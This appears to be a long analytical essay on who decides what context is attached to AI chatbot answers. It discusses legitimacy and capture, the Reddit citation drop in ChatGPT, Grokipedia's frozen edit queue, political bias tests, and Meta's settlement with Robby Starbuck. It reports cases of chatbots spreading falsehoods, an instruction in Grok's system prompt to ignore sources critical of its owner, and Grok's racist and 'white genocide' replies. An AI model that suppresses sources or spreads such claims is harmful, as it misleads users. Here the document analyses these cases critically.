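# Who decides what context is attached to AI answers: legitimacy, error and capture

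## What it means to annotate an AI answer, and what legitimacy and capture are

Annotating an AI answer means attaching context to it without changing the answer itself. The context may be a warning, a correction, a reliability score or a note that the point is disputed. The annotator is whoever produces the context or decides which pieces of it users see, and may be a company, a newsroom, a crowd of volunteers, a government office or another AI system. Few organisations annotate AI answers yet, so most of the evidence on how such arrangements work and go wrong comes from fact-checking, the notes that users write on social media posts, and the boards that review platforms' decisions about content.

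A case from May 2026 shows annotation in its simplest form. ChatGPT cited TASS, the Russian state news agency, in an answer about Ukrainian border crossings. A browser extension displayed a score of 15 out of 100 beside the citation, with advice to "proceed with maximum caution". The extension belongs to NewsGuard (2026), a company whose journalists rate news sites for reliability. For readers who pay $4.95 a month, it shows the company's scores next to the sources that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini cite, whether the scores are good or bad.

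The score rates TASS as a publisher and contains no information about border crossings. TASS may well have had the facts right that day. The reader has to work out what the rating implies for the answer.

People disagree about how badly readers need such help, and even about what counts as a bad answer. NewsGuard, which has a product to sell, reports that leading chatbots repeat false claims on controversial news topics 28.79 percent of the time. Three months later, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) described a test, run with NewsGuard, in which the chatbots did surprisingly well. Google, whose products were among those tested, still objected to the method. Its spokesperson said many of the responses marked as failures had given users useful context and links.

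### What annotation is not

The obvious alternative is to change the answer. Google told NPR that it had already updated some of the responses in the test. A reader who saw the old version gets no notice of this, and a reader who sees the new one cannot tell that there was an old one. Annotation keeps the answer and the objection both in view, which is much of its appeal to anyone nervous about a central editor. It is also a weaker remedy. When NewsGuard grades chatbots for its *AI False Claims Monitor*, it counts a response as misinformation if the chatbot repeats a false claim "only with a caveat urging caution". By that standard a bare caution does little for a false statement, whoever adds it. (A caveat that the model writes into its own reply is part of the answer. A banner that the company displays underneath is an annotation.)

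Another remedy is for the chatbot to refuse to answer, which misleads nobody but also tells the user nothing and leaves nothing to annotate. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that in 2024 developers trained most chatbots to decline most questions about news and politics. A year later, the chatbots answered every one of NewsGuard's test prompts, and the share of responses containing false information had risen from 18 to 35 percent. Annotators have more work to do as chatbots answer more questions.

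Marking content as AI-made is easier to confuse with annotation, because it also labels an answer. Article 50 of the EU AI Act now requires such marks. *Transparency as Architecture* (Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes its provisions. One paragraph covers systems that interact directly with people. Another requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-detectable form, as far as this is technically feasible. The rest cover emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, as well as deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public. The marking duty has exemptions, including one for systems that merely assist with standard editing. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), the duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December for systems already on the market.

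Asharq Al-Awsat's *Made by AI?* (2026) describes the goal as letting Europeans know at once whether what they see online is real or fake. "Fake" there refers to origin, so a correct answer about tomorrow's tides and an incorrect one carry the same mark. A chatbot could comply fully with Article 50 and still cite TASS without comment. Marking and annotation do overlap in one case. Schmitt and colleagues argue that automated fact-checking systems cannot use the editing exemption, because they assign truth values to claims and do not just help an editor with presentation. If they are right, an annotation written by an AI system will need its own mark saying that AI made it.

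AI developers also use "annotation" in an unrelated sense, for the tags that workers attach to the examples a model learns from. Workers add these tags before the model answers anything, and users never see them.

### Five decisions

Every annotation system, however informal, has to settle five things.

1. Which answers does anyone examine? NewsGuard's extension works on citations, and its ratings cover more than 13,000 sites. A misleading answer that cites nothing passes without comment. A misleading answer that gets no annotation is a missed flag.
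2. Who drafts the context? Here it is NewsGuard's analysts, who rated TASS as a publisher and never saw the answer about border crossings.
3. Who decides whether the context appears? In this case a fixed rule does the job: if the chatbot cites a rated site, the score shows. Other systems leave it to an editor, a vote or the AI company. The reader has a part in it too, by subscribing or not.
4. How prominently does it appear? A number beside the link reaches everyone who reads the answer with the extension on. The longer write-up behind the number, which NewsGuard calls a "Nutrition Label", reaches only those who open it.
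5. How does an annotation get corrected? An annotation that marks an accurate answer as wrong or misleading is a false flag. A mistake in a source's score is worse than a mistake in a single note, because it reappears beside every answer that cites the source. If a wrong annotation harms someone and nobody has to explain it, fix it or pay for it, there is an accountability gap.

Different people can make these decisions, and whoever makes one can undermine the work done on the others. An annotator's notes might all be true, carefully sourced and promptly corrected, but if the annotator examines only answers that mention candidates of one party, readers will come away thinking that AI systems are unreliable about that party and reliable about its rivals. An auditor who checks the notes one by one will find nothing wrong. Decisions about prominence can also mislead readers, because moving a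 true note behind an extra click can hide it nearly as well as deleting it, and draws less attention.

Understanding who controls the context requires asking who decides which notes are displayed, as well as who writes them. A system can recruit thousands of volunteers to draft notes and still leave the decisive choice to two engineers who set the threshold for display.

### Legitimacy: the right to decide, and belief in that right

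Legitimacy has two meanings, and people arguing about annotators often switch between them. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) separates the two in discussing bodies such as the World Trade Organization. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has that right. A survey can settle only whether an institution is legitimate in the sociological sense. From here on, "legitimacy" is used in the normative sense.

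An annotator can have users' trust without being legitimate, and the reverse. Suppose a hacker finds a way to slip corrections into everybody's chat window, every correction is accurate, and users come to trust them. The hacker deserves that trust on the facts but has no right to be in the window. A well-run public panel might have every right to attach notes and find that half the country ignores them. Trust can also outlast the reasons for it, when people stay with an annotator mainly because they already rely on it. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that nobody can master every subject, so everyone depends on the word of others, and increasingly on the word of AI systems. That makes it pressing to know what justifies the trust, as distinct from how much of it there is. The same applies to trust in whoever annotates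 those systems' answers.

According to Buchanan and Keohane, if an institution has this right, the people concerned have reasons to comply that do not depend on liking the particular rule. They give the example of a club, where a member who has agreed to follow the rules has a reason to follow them whether or not a given rule is any good. An institution that has support only when people approve of its latest decision does not have authority in this sense.

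Philosophers who write about states usually take legitimacy to include a duty to obey and a licence to coerce. An annotator commands nobody, so it needs a weaker standard. Buchanan and Keohane propose one for global institutions, which requires only that others have moral reasons to comply, or at least not to interfere. For an annotator, that might mean that a reader gives a note some weight before checking it, that an AI company does not quietly suppress it, and that a publisher with a poor score contests the score through the annotator's own procedure instead of trying to ruin the annotator.

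Consumer choice does a lot to justify an annotator to its users, but rather little to justify it to the publishers it rates. A reader who pays for NewsGuard's extension has consented to it and can cancel. A small newspaper with a low score never consented, yet the score appears in strangers' conversations. An annotation that an AI company shows to everyone by default needs even more justification, because the readers did not choose it either.

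### Three grounds for the right to decide

Political scientists usually hold that legitimacy depends on who had a say, how fair the procedure was and how good the results are.

Two of the three come from the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf. His *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998) treats Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people as two separate arguments for why anyone should accept a collective decision they dislike. A decision has input legitimacy ("by the people") if it started from the real preferences of those it binds. It has output legitimacy ("for the people") if it serves their common interest by solving problems that they could not solve alone, through the market, or by voluntary cooperation.

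Scharpf argues that majority rule justifies a decision to the minority only if the majority gives some weight to the minority's welfare, which takes a sense of common identity that many groups lack. Requiring consensus avoids that difficulty but may block any effective decision. An annotator that lets users vote faces the same choice. If a simple majority decides, the larger camp can put notes on the smaller camp's favourite answers, but if broad agreement is required, many misleading answers will go without a note. Output legitimacy depends on limiting what the powerful may do as well as on solving problems, and Scharpf lists individual rights and independent courts among the safeguards.

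In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Schmidt (2010) calls the quality of the procedure between inputs and outputs "throughput legitimacy". It covers how efficiently the process runs, whether those in charge answer for their decisions, whether outsiders can see how the process works, and whether affected groups are heard. In *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, Schmidt and Wood (2019) explain that answering for a decision involves giving information about it, facing discussion of it, and risking some sanction for misconduct. An annotator that publishes its reasons but never has to respond to anyone meets only the first of these three requirements.

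The three grounds cannot all make up for one another equally. On the usual view, good results can make up for a lack of participation, and participation can excuse poor results. Schmidt and Wood hold that even an excellent procedure cannot make up for bad results or for shutting people out, whereas a bad procedure can cast doubt on everything else. This matters for annotators because procedure is the easiest of the three to supply. A company can publish guidelines, an appeals form and a quarterly report without giving outsiders a say or producing good notes.

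In a later article in German, Scharpf wrote that on further reflection he would give output priority over the other grounds of legitimacy, because the point of having authority is to reach goals that people cannot reach without it. This argument has some force for annotation, since an annotator exists to help readers avoid error, and consultation cannot make up for notes that mislead them. But when the subject is politics, output is also the hardest ground to agree on, because the dispute is often about which notes are correct. Legitimacy then has to rest more on the other two grounds.

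Buchanan and Keohane propose three criteria of their own. An institution must not persist in serious injustice, it must provide benefits that no feasible alternative would provide significantly better, and it must not depart grossly from its own declared procedures and goals. They call the third criterion integrity. Their example of failure is the United Nations Oil-for-Food programme, under which more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein's circle while the bodies in charge skipped the UN's own accountability procedures. An institution's claim to legitimacy is stronger the more of these criteria it meets and the more fully it meets them.

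They also insist that legitimacy requires less than justice, because people who disagree about what justice requires could never jointly support an institution if each accepted only a fully just one. The parallel for annotators is accuracy. An annotator can make mistakes and keep its right to decide, provided that it does better than the available alternatives, including no annotation, and follows its own rules. Outsiders need information to check this, and Buchanan and Keohane warn that institutions may withhold it or make it too hard to get. For annotation, information is scarcest about the first of the five decisions, because anyone can count published notes but there is no record of the answers that nobody examined.

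### Capture

An institution can start with a fair claim to decide and later come to serve someone else. The classic account is the economist George Stigler's 1971 paper *The theory of economic regulation*, which argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and runs mainly for the industry's benefit. The paper has become the standard reference for "regulatory capture", although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in it.

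Stigler's best evidence concerned trucks. In the early 1930s American states limited the weight of trucks, ostensibly to protect the roads. He compared the limits across states and found that heavier trucks were legal where farmers owned more of them and where railway journeys were longer, so that trucks took less business from trains. Road quality mattered too. The rules in Texas and Louisiana revealed the aim of protecting railways, since they allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served a single railway station but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Stigler argued that the public tolerates such rules because voting on each one would take citizens far more trouble than it is worth to them, while the industry has every reason to pay attention. Readers of AI answers are in much the same position, because a wrong note may greatly harm the company or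 candidate it concerns while doing little harm to each reader.

Stigler held that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects", so we can learn a rule's purpose by finding out who gains from it. This inference is weak because every rule leaves somebody better off, so a search for winners always succeeds. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think it has made it far too easy to allege capture. The same problem applies to annotation, since any note on an answer about one firm's product helps that firm's competitors, and any note on an answer about a politician helps an opponent.

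Carpenter and Moss therefore set three conditions for claiming capture. The accuser must define the public interest specifically enough to be proved wrong. Policy must have shifted away from that interest and towards the special interest. And the special interest must have acted intentionally, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Showing that it had a motive or that it benefited is not enough. Carpenter and Moss write mostly about regulated industries, but they allow that labour unions or activists can also be responsible for capture, and nothing in the test excludes a political party or a government.

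The first requirement looks like the hardest to apply to annotators, because people have long disagreed about what the public interest is. Carpenter, writing for ProMarket, proposed inferring it from the statutes a legislature has passed. Most annotators have no statute, but they usually have a published purpose, such as flagging misleading answers whatever their source, and outsiders can use evidence to argue about whether they have departed from it. A published purpose is an imperfect substitute, because an interested party that gains influence early enough can write it to suit itself.

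Capture also varies in degree and direction. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when the public still gains something from the institution, and strong when the public would do better to abolish or replace it. They suspect most real cases are weak, which is a reason to repair institutions rather than abolish them. Stigler worried about industries that acquire rules to keep rivals out, while Carpenter and Moss describe corrosive capture, in which an interest group gets rules loosened or left unenforced. In an annotator, corrosive capture would show up as missed flags, milder wording and smaller type.

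Suppose an annotator promises to flag misleading health claims in AI answers, whoever sells the product. A supplement maker that supplies a third of the annotator's budget threatens to withdraw the money. Within a month, notes on answers about the company's pills move behind a "learn more" button, while notes about other firms' pills stay where they were. This case meets the test, even though every note is still accurate, because the annotator had a stated purpose and shifted away from it after a threat from the company that gained.

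If instead an analyst marks a correct answer about a drug's dosage as wrong because they consulted an outdated leaflet, and sales of a rival drug go up, this is honest error. The rival drug's maker benefits but did nothing to cause the mistake. If such errors kept favouring the same company, someone should check for contact between it and the analyst.

A profession's shared outlook is harder to tell from capture. Suppose an annotator's staff all trained at the same few business newspapers. They treat the central bank's forecasts as settled fact and add "economists dispute this" whenever an AI answer relies on a trade union's figures. The slant is consistent, but nobody arranged it. The legal scholar James Kwak uses the term "cultural capture" for regulators absorbing an industry's way of seeing things. Carpenter and Moss accept this as a kind of capture only if the industry deliberately set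 out to shape the climate of opinion for its own benefit. The staff's slant would qualify if a bankers' association had designed and paid for their training to instil that view. Otherwise, the complaint against the staff is about legitimacy, because people with other views had no say in the notes.

A standard of proof this high will miss some real cases of capture. Carpenter and Moss acknowledge this but argue that false accusations are currently the more common mistake. The standard seems right for deciding whether an annotator *has been* captured, but it would be a poor rule for designing one, since no proof of bribery is needed to decide that a supplement maker should not supply a third of the budget.

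The most common accusation of capture is the easiest to analyse. Suppose an AI answer states that a proposed tax will cost every household £900 a year. The annotator correctly adds that the figure applies only to the richest tenth, and the party campaigning against the tax calls the annotator a tool of the government. The party has lost an argument, but so far it has not shown that the annotator departed from its purpose or that the government played any part. The annotator still owes the party a hearing and a reason. If it can supply neither, the party has a fair complaint, but a different one from capture.

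## When the AI company controls the context around its own answers

The company that runs a chatbot already has more control over context than any outside annotator is likely to get. It decides which web pages the chatbot searches and which it cites. It writes the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, and can use them to require a caveat or a link on certain topics. It also designs the screen, so it decides how large a warning is and whether there is space for an outsider's note.

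Chatbots usually display a fixed line near the text box saying that the model can make mistakes. Because the line is the same for every answer, it cannot help a user tell a good answer from a bad one. Links to official sources appear only with some answers. Before the 2024 American election, OpenAI had ChatGPT send people who asked how to vote to CanIVote.org, a site run by an association of state officials. Such a link gives the user a better place to look without judging the answer. A built-in checker goes further and judges the answer itself. In 2023 Google gave its chatbot, then called Bard, a button that ran the chatbot's statements through Google Search and highlighted those that the results seemed to support or contradict. This is annotation in the full sense, although Google both produced the answer and ran the check.

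Citations probably matter more than any of these, because the choice of sources shapes the answer as well as the context beside it. Citations also determine which NewsGuard scores appear, so a company that changes its chatbot's sources changes these outside annotations.

### Reddit's fall in ChatGPT

A chatbot draws on the text its company trained it on and, for anything recent, on pages it looks up while composing the answer. Klonick and DiResta (2026), in *Invisible Source Skew*, argue that a company's routine decisions about both sources can change what the public reads without anyone outside the company noticing. Their main example is Reddit, the discussion site.

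Promptwatch, a company that tracks chatbots' citations for marketers, found that Reddit supplied 3.83 percent of ChatGPT Search's citations between 18 July and 7 August 2026. The share slipped on 8 August, fell below 1 percent on 14 August and averaged 0.52 percent over the four days starting then. OpenAI had not announced anything about Reddit.

The most obvious explanation, a change in how ChatGPT searches, fits the first dip in Reddit's citations but not the collapse six days later, as Search Engine Journal's *Why Reddit’s ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn’t Fully Explained* points out. ChatGPT turns a user's question into one or more background searches, and on 8 August the proportion of these confined to a single named website jumped from 0.37 to 16.8 percent. Promptwatch warned that a fault in its own data collection might be to blame, according to Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations*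 (2026), but that now looks unlikely because another tracking company, Brandlight, found much the same thing. Its report *The August Citation Shift* (2026) put the fall in Reddit's share of ChatGPT citations at 88.9 percent in the week to 16 August.

Reddit may have contributed to the fall in its ChatGPT citations by requiring logins on an older version of its site, starting in July. *Reddit fell out of ChatGPT's citations, not out of the model* considers this explanation possible but less interesting than a change in retrieval. Citations of Reddit also fell by 11 and 31 percent in two of Google's AI products over the same period, which would fit a cause on Reddit's side. But those falls are far smaller than the one in ChatGPT, so OpenAI probably changed something, though only OpenAI knows what.

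Outsiders tried to find out why ChatGPT was citing Reddit less. Willison (2026), in *ChatGPT search now uses the site:operator at scale*, describes looking for a new instruction against using Reddit. OpenAI hides its system prompts, and the best collection of leaked ones showed no relevant change. The closest OpenAI came to an announcement was a notice on 6 August that an update would make one model "more reliable with facts" and its answers more focused. Gizmodo asked OpenAI about the change and had received no reply by publication. *The internet's most-cited source vanished from ChatGPT in four days*, by the marketing agency Something Inc., reports that OpenAI told other reporters that it sets no fixed level of visibility for any site and that ChatGPT still cites Reddit. Both statements may be true, but they don't explain the drop.

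The change may well have improved ChatGPT. A joke on Reddit was once the reason that Google's AI search recommended glue for keeping cheese on pizza. But people also use Reddit to compare experiences of chemotherapy, and a user who valued those accounts had no way of knowing that ChatGPT had largely stopped citing them. The user could not object to a change that nobody had told them about, and Reddit had no public procedure for demanding a reason, even though it licenses its content to OpenAI. (Reddit said the drop had no meaningful impact on its business.)

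Analysts spent weeks investigating an earlier fall in ChatGPT's citations of Reddit, in September 2025, but never settled the cause. One theory was that Google had stopped letting automated tools fetch 100 search results at a time, which cut off the lower-ranked results where Reddit threads often appear. If so, Google changed what ChatGPT cited, perhaps without meaning to.

Financial ties between OpenAI and Reddit give outsiders another reason to want an explanation. OpenAI licensed Reddit's content in 2024. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had been one of Reddit's largest shareholders when Reddit went public earlier that year, Fortune (2024) reported. The companies said that OpenAI's chief operating officer led the deal and that its independent directors approved it. The collapse in citations does not suggest favouritism towards Reddit, but outsiders would have been just as unable to find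 out why if Reddit's share of citations had tripled.

### Grokipedia's frozen corrections

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, writes and edits the encyclopedia Grokipedia. Readers can only suggest changes, which Grok approves or rejects. In the first months, the median decision took about three minutes, and by early 2026 Grok was submitting most of the suggestions itself, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026).

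Grokipedia stopped deciding on suggested edits around 24 April 2026. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, noticed suggestions that had been in the queue for more than six weeks. They first wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive topics, so they submitted a dull, well-documented fact, that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June. It stayed "in review", as did other users' requests to add the same fact. They then examined 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits and found no decision dated within the past three months. The queue held 13,002 suggestions. Archived copies of about 480 articles, taken before and after 24 April, showed no change to the text.

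Spam does not explain the halt, since factual corrections made up 97 percent of submissions and Grok had accepted about three quarters of them before April.

A reader would have had trouble noticing any of this, because the articles looked as authoritative as before and a public feed of edits had disappeared by early March. The log on each article was also unreliable. After a mass rewrite in March, the site relabelled many accepted suggestions as rejected, including nine of ten early edits to the entry on the actress Prunella Scales, although the article appeared to include those edits. People could still submit corrections through the suggestion form, but nothing processed them, so anyone with a false statement in their Grokipedia biography had nobody to appeal to.

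Other AI systems also cite Grokipedia. DiResta and Robertson report an estimate of roughly 356,000 citations, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with about 25 million for Wikipedia. The estimate dates from March, before the freeze, so it indicates Grokipedia's reach but not how many outdated facts spread afterwards. Still, a ChatGPT user who saw Grokipedia cited in July would have needed to know about the stalled queue to discount the citation properly.

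The freeze lasted about five months. By 1 October, Grokipedia had begun accepting edits again and had redesigned its page of live edits, according to IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026), a Chinese technology report.

Neither episode looks like capture, since nobody has identified an interested party that arranged it. Klonick and DiResta stress how mundane such decisions are and give another example, this one involving training data. In August Google won a bankruptcy auction for the internal records of Spirit Airlines, a defunct American carrier, with a bid of $10 million. Google said the records, which include about 100 million emails, would help improve its products and AI models. The sale was not yet final when Klonick and DiResta wrote, and the airline's flight attendants had objected on privacy grounds. A bankruptcy court exists to raise money for creditors, so nobody involved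 had to ask what a model might learn about business from the files of a company that failed. If the records do influence a model's answers, readers won't be able to tell from the citations, and outside annotators will have nothing to rate.

### How companies test themselves for political bias

Companies publish some evidence of their own fairness. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a test of political bias in late 2025, while the Trump administration was campaigning against what it called "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025).

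OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a set of about 500 questions, covering 100 topics from five political angles each. The neutral question on immigration asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged conservative version begins "Our country is being invaded". A second AI model then scored each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It looked for five faults:

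- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing to answer without a valid reason

The worst scores for two older models were 0.138 and 0.107, and the newer GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. Charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did.

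OpenAI also ran the grader on a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. As OpenAI says, that figure is low partly because few people ask politically slanted questions. If one response in a thousand were political, nearly a tenth of those could be biased and the estimate would still be correct.

Anthropic's test compares pairs of answers. The tester might ask a model to argue for the Democrats' healthcare policy and then, separately, for the Republicans'. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score for even-handedness. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports results from 1,350 such pairs across 150 topics. Anthropic's two models scored 95 and 94 percent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97, xAI's Grok 4 96, OpenAI's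 GPT-5 89 and Meta's Llama 4 66. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a ranking with two rivals slightly ahead. The test conditions were not quite equal, however, because Claude ran with its system prompt while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one, and Anthropic has found that system prompts can noticeably change the result.

A Claude model graded all the answers, including its own. Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade some of the same pairs, and the two models agreed on even-handedness 92 percent of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85 percent of the time. This makes it less likely that Claude simply favoured its own answers, but models trained on much the same text could share a blind spot. The two models also did not always apply the standard in the same way. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair as even-handed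 when one answer sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked.

Companies have released newer models since, so the scores are weak evidence about the chatbots of late 2026. The test designs are more informative, but they omit a lot. OpenAI excluded answers that involve web search, reasoning that separate systems handle retrieval and source selection, so its test could not have detected any political effect of a change like the one that hit Reddit. Even-handedness also differs from accuracy, since a model can write two equally polished essays and base one on a false statistic.

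Both tests compare left with right. Neither measures whether a chatbot is less critical of the company that made it, for example when a user asks about a lawsuit against that company, though this is the bias one would most expect when a company controls the context around its own answers. The company also chooses the definition of bias and decides whether to publish. Anthropic reduced that problem by releasing its prompts and grading instructions so that others can rerun the test. OpenAI published a simplified version of its grading instructions, and outsiders cannot repeat the estimate it made from users' private conversations. OpenAI has also held feedback sessions with civil society groups from across the political spectrum, which let some of them give their views but gave them no power over the result. Audits by outsiders avoid some of these problems but have others.

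### Grok's instructions

One edit to a system prompt can alter millions of answers. In February 2025, Grok's system prompt briefly included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. On 14 May someone changed the prompt again, and Grok's replies about unrelated subjects began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that Musk has promoted.

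xAI blamed unauthorised changes both times. After the May incident, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, it said that whoever made the edit had got round its review process. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks on employees' changes and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. Publication soon proved useful. In July xAI reversed another set of instructions after Grok posted racist replies, an episode covered by The Decoder (2025), and this time outsiders could read the published prompt, with its line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

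Of these changes, the February instruction comes closest to capture, though the public evidence doesn't prove that it was. xAI presents Grok as an AI that seeks the truth, which is specific enough to argue about, and hiding a class of sources because they criticise the owner plainly departs from it. But Carpenter and Moss's test also requires intent. Musk stood to gain, but xAI says an employee acted without permission. The change was also brief, whereas capture is a steady diversion.

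Outsiders also have almost no way to prove it. xAI investigated itself and did not name the person responsible for the May change, so the only people who could confirm or refute its account work for the company. If Musk did order either change, owning the company would be a poor defence, because an owner may decide what a chatbot is for but should not advertise one purpose to users while following another.

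### Meta and Robby Starbuck

Robby Starbuck is an American activist known for campaigns against companies' diversity programmes. In April 2025 he sued Meta because its chatbot had falsely said that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He said he had been in Tennessee that day, and he sought more than $5 million in damages, Fortune reported. Meta replied that it had already released updates to its models and would release more.

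The two sides settled in August. Duffy's *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor* quotes a joint statement in which Starbuck and Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said that Meta had made "tremendous strides" on accuracy and political bias since engaging with Starbuck, and that they would work together on both. Meta would not discuss any payment or say whether it had other advisers of this kind. The settlement came weeks after Trump signed an order against partisan bias in AI that the federal government buys, and months after Meta dropped its partnerships with outside fact-checkers.

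Starbuck exerted his influence openly. He told Fox News Digital that he would continue "as a voice for conservatives", in a statement carried by Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim*. But nobody has shown that Meta's chatbot then became less accurate or less fair, and without such evidence the charge of capture fails. Starbuck's advice may have made it fairer, or Meta may have ignored him. Saved answers to the same political questions from before and after the settlement would help to resolve this, as would a list of what he recommended and what Meta adopted.

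The arrangement still has a legitimacy problem. Starbuck had a real grievance, and a person whom a chatbot falsely places at a riot deserves a correction and perhaps compensation, but neither requires giving him a say in how the chatbot handles politics for everyone else. LGBTQ groups criticised the appointment, as Attitude reported, and Meta has disclosed no comparable role for people who share their views. Starbuck may sincerely want to fix the problem for everybody, as he said, but the way he gained his role suggests to other activists that they can gain influence over an AI company's answers by suing it.

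### What speaks for company control

The company has advantages that no outsider can match. It can examine every answer, including those that cite nothing, and record which searches the chatbot ran and which pages it read, while Promptwatch sees only the answers to prompts it tracks. The company can also correct an error in every conversation within hours, whereas an outside annotator must first find the error and then persuade someone to display the note. Responsibility is also clearer because the company made the product. Starbuck knew whom to sue, but if an outside annotator had put a misleading note on the answer, the annotator and the company might have blamed each other.

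But the company has a conflict of interest, even if its intentions are good. A warning beside an answer makes the product look worse, while failing to flag a misleading answer does the company little harm, because most users never learn they were misled. The company may also depend on the goodwill of publishers that license it their content, or fear a government or a litigant. Any of them can press for a change that no user will see.

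The company's advantages help it most in finding errors and fixing them quickly, but they don't entitle it to be the only judge of whether it did so fairly. Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and Google Research, argue that trustworthy AI systems need to be open to being proved wrong, with technical systems that record where information came from. Companies could take a modest step in that direction by keeping a dated public log of changes to their system prompts and large shifts in the sources their chatbots cite. xAI and Anthropic already publish system prompts, so logging changes to them is clearly feasible.

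The best objection to the other half is that marketers would exploit it. An industry now tries to get its clients' pages into AI answers, and a detailed account of how a chatbot chooses sources would help it. But a monthly table of how often the chatbot cites each major site would not show how it chooses them, and companies such as Promptwatch already sell marketers estimates of the same figures.

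## Professional fact-checkers and source raters

Fact-checking journalists are obvious candidates to judge an AI company's answers because they don't work for the company and already have methods for checking claims. They developed those methods on politicians' speeches and social media posts, which, unlike most AI answers, are usually public and stay the same long enough for someone to check them.

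### From claim to correction

In 2022 a claim spread that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21 percent pay rise. Before checking it, a newsroom had to decide that it was worth the effort. Fact-checkers generally choose statements of fact that many people have seen or that could do harm if false, and they try not to check opinions. They then look for evidence in primary sources, interviews and public data. In this case they found that lawmakers' salaries had not changed since 2009, although a spending bill had raised their office budgets.

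Checkers then give a verdict, which Ballotpedia's *The methodologies of fact-checking* treats as the most important part of their method. Snopes, a website that began by debunking urban legends, rated the claim about pay False. PolitiFact, which specialises in American politics, rated it Mostly False because of the office budgets. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, use these ratings to show how two checkers can agree on the facts and still publish different verdicts.

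Fact-checkers use different scales, which is part of the difficulty. PolitiFact has six levels, from True to Pants on Fire, and a panel of editors votes on each rating. Snopes has five levels and extra categories such as Miscaptioned and Satire. FactCheck.org explains its findings without a scale. Ratings are quick to read, but Poynter (2017) warned that they can become the only thing readers notice, and that choosing one is an editorial method, not a scientific one.

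The last step is to correct the verdict when new evidence turns up or the checker finds its own mistake. A verdict can go out of date quickly. After the rapper DMX had a heart attack in April 2021, a rumour spread that he had taken a COVID-19 vaccine days earlier. Snopes rated it Unproven, and three days later PolitiFact rated it False.

Fact-checkers could not review AI answers one at a time. Duke University's Reporters' Lab counted 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide in June 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *2026 census*). In the first five months of 2025, fact-checkers published about 38,000 articles with ClaimReview, a tag that helps search engines find fact-checks. ChatGPT answers more questions than that every minute, mostly in private and often with new wording.

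A more practical approach is to check a claim once and let software attach the result to every answer that repeats it. But the software can match the wrong claims. Lee and colleagues used a program to pair claims from Snopes with claims from PolitiFact, and it matched a statement that five people died during the Capitol riot with a statement that only one did. In at least 57 of 749 pairs, the two claims differed on the key point. Current AI models would probably do better than that program, which relied on counting words, but no journalist would have approved any false flags they produced.

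### Who accredits the checkers, and who pays

Anyone can call themselves a fact-checker. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), part of the Poynter Institute, an American journalism nonprofit, tries to distinguish reliable fact-checkers from the rest. It launched a code of principles in September 2016 and began vetting applicants the following January. The code was voluntary, but it became more like a licence because Facebook had by then made signing it a condition for joining its own fact-checking programme (IFCN, *International Fact Checking Network fact checkers code of principles*, 2021).

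Signatories of the International Fact-Checking Network promise to be non-partisan and fair, to be open about their sources, funding and methods, and to correct mistakes honestly. External assessors judge whether they do so, according to the network's *Signatories*. The assessment is annual and includes peer review, according to the network's *An open letter to Mark Zuckerberg from the world’s fact-checkers* (2025). European checkers have a second scheme, run by the European Fact-Checking Standards Network. For assessors, it picks journalism professors, researchers and media consultants who know the politics of the applicant's country.

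Outsiders can inspect much of this. Full Fact's *International networks* points readers to the British fact-checker's applications and assessments since 2017, all of which are public. Accreditation is also in demand. Dubawa, a West African fact-checker, reported that the IFCN received 61 new applications in 2023 and had to stop taking more while it dealt with them.

All this is evidence of what Schmidt calls throughput legitimacy, because the assessors look at how a fact-checker works. They do not re-check its verdicts, so a signatory could follow every rule and still be wrong. The public also has no say in who joins.

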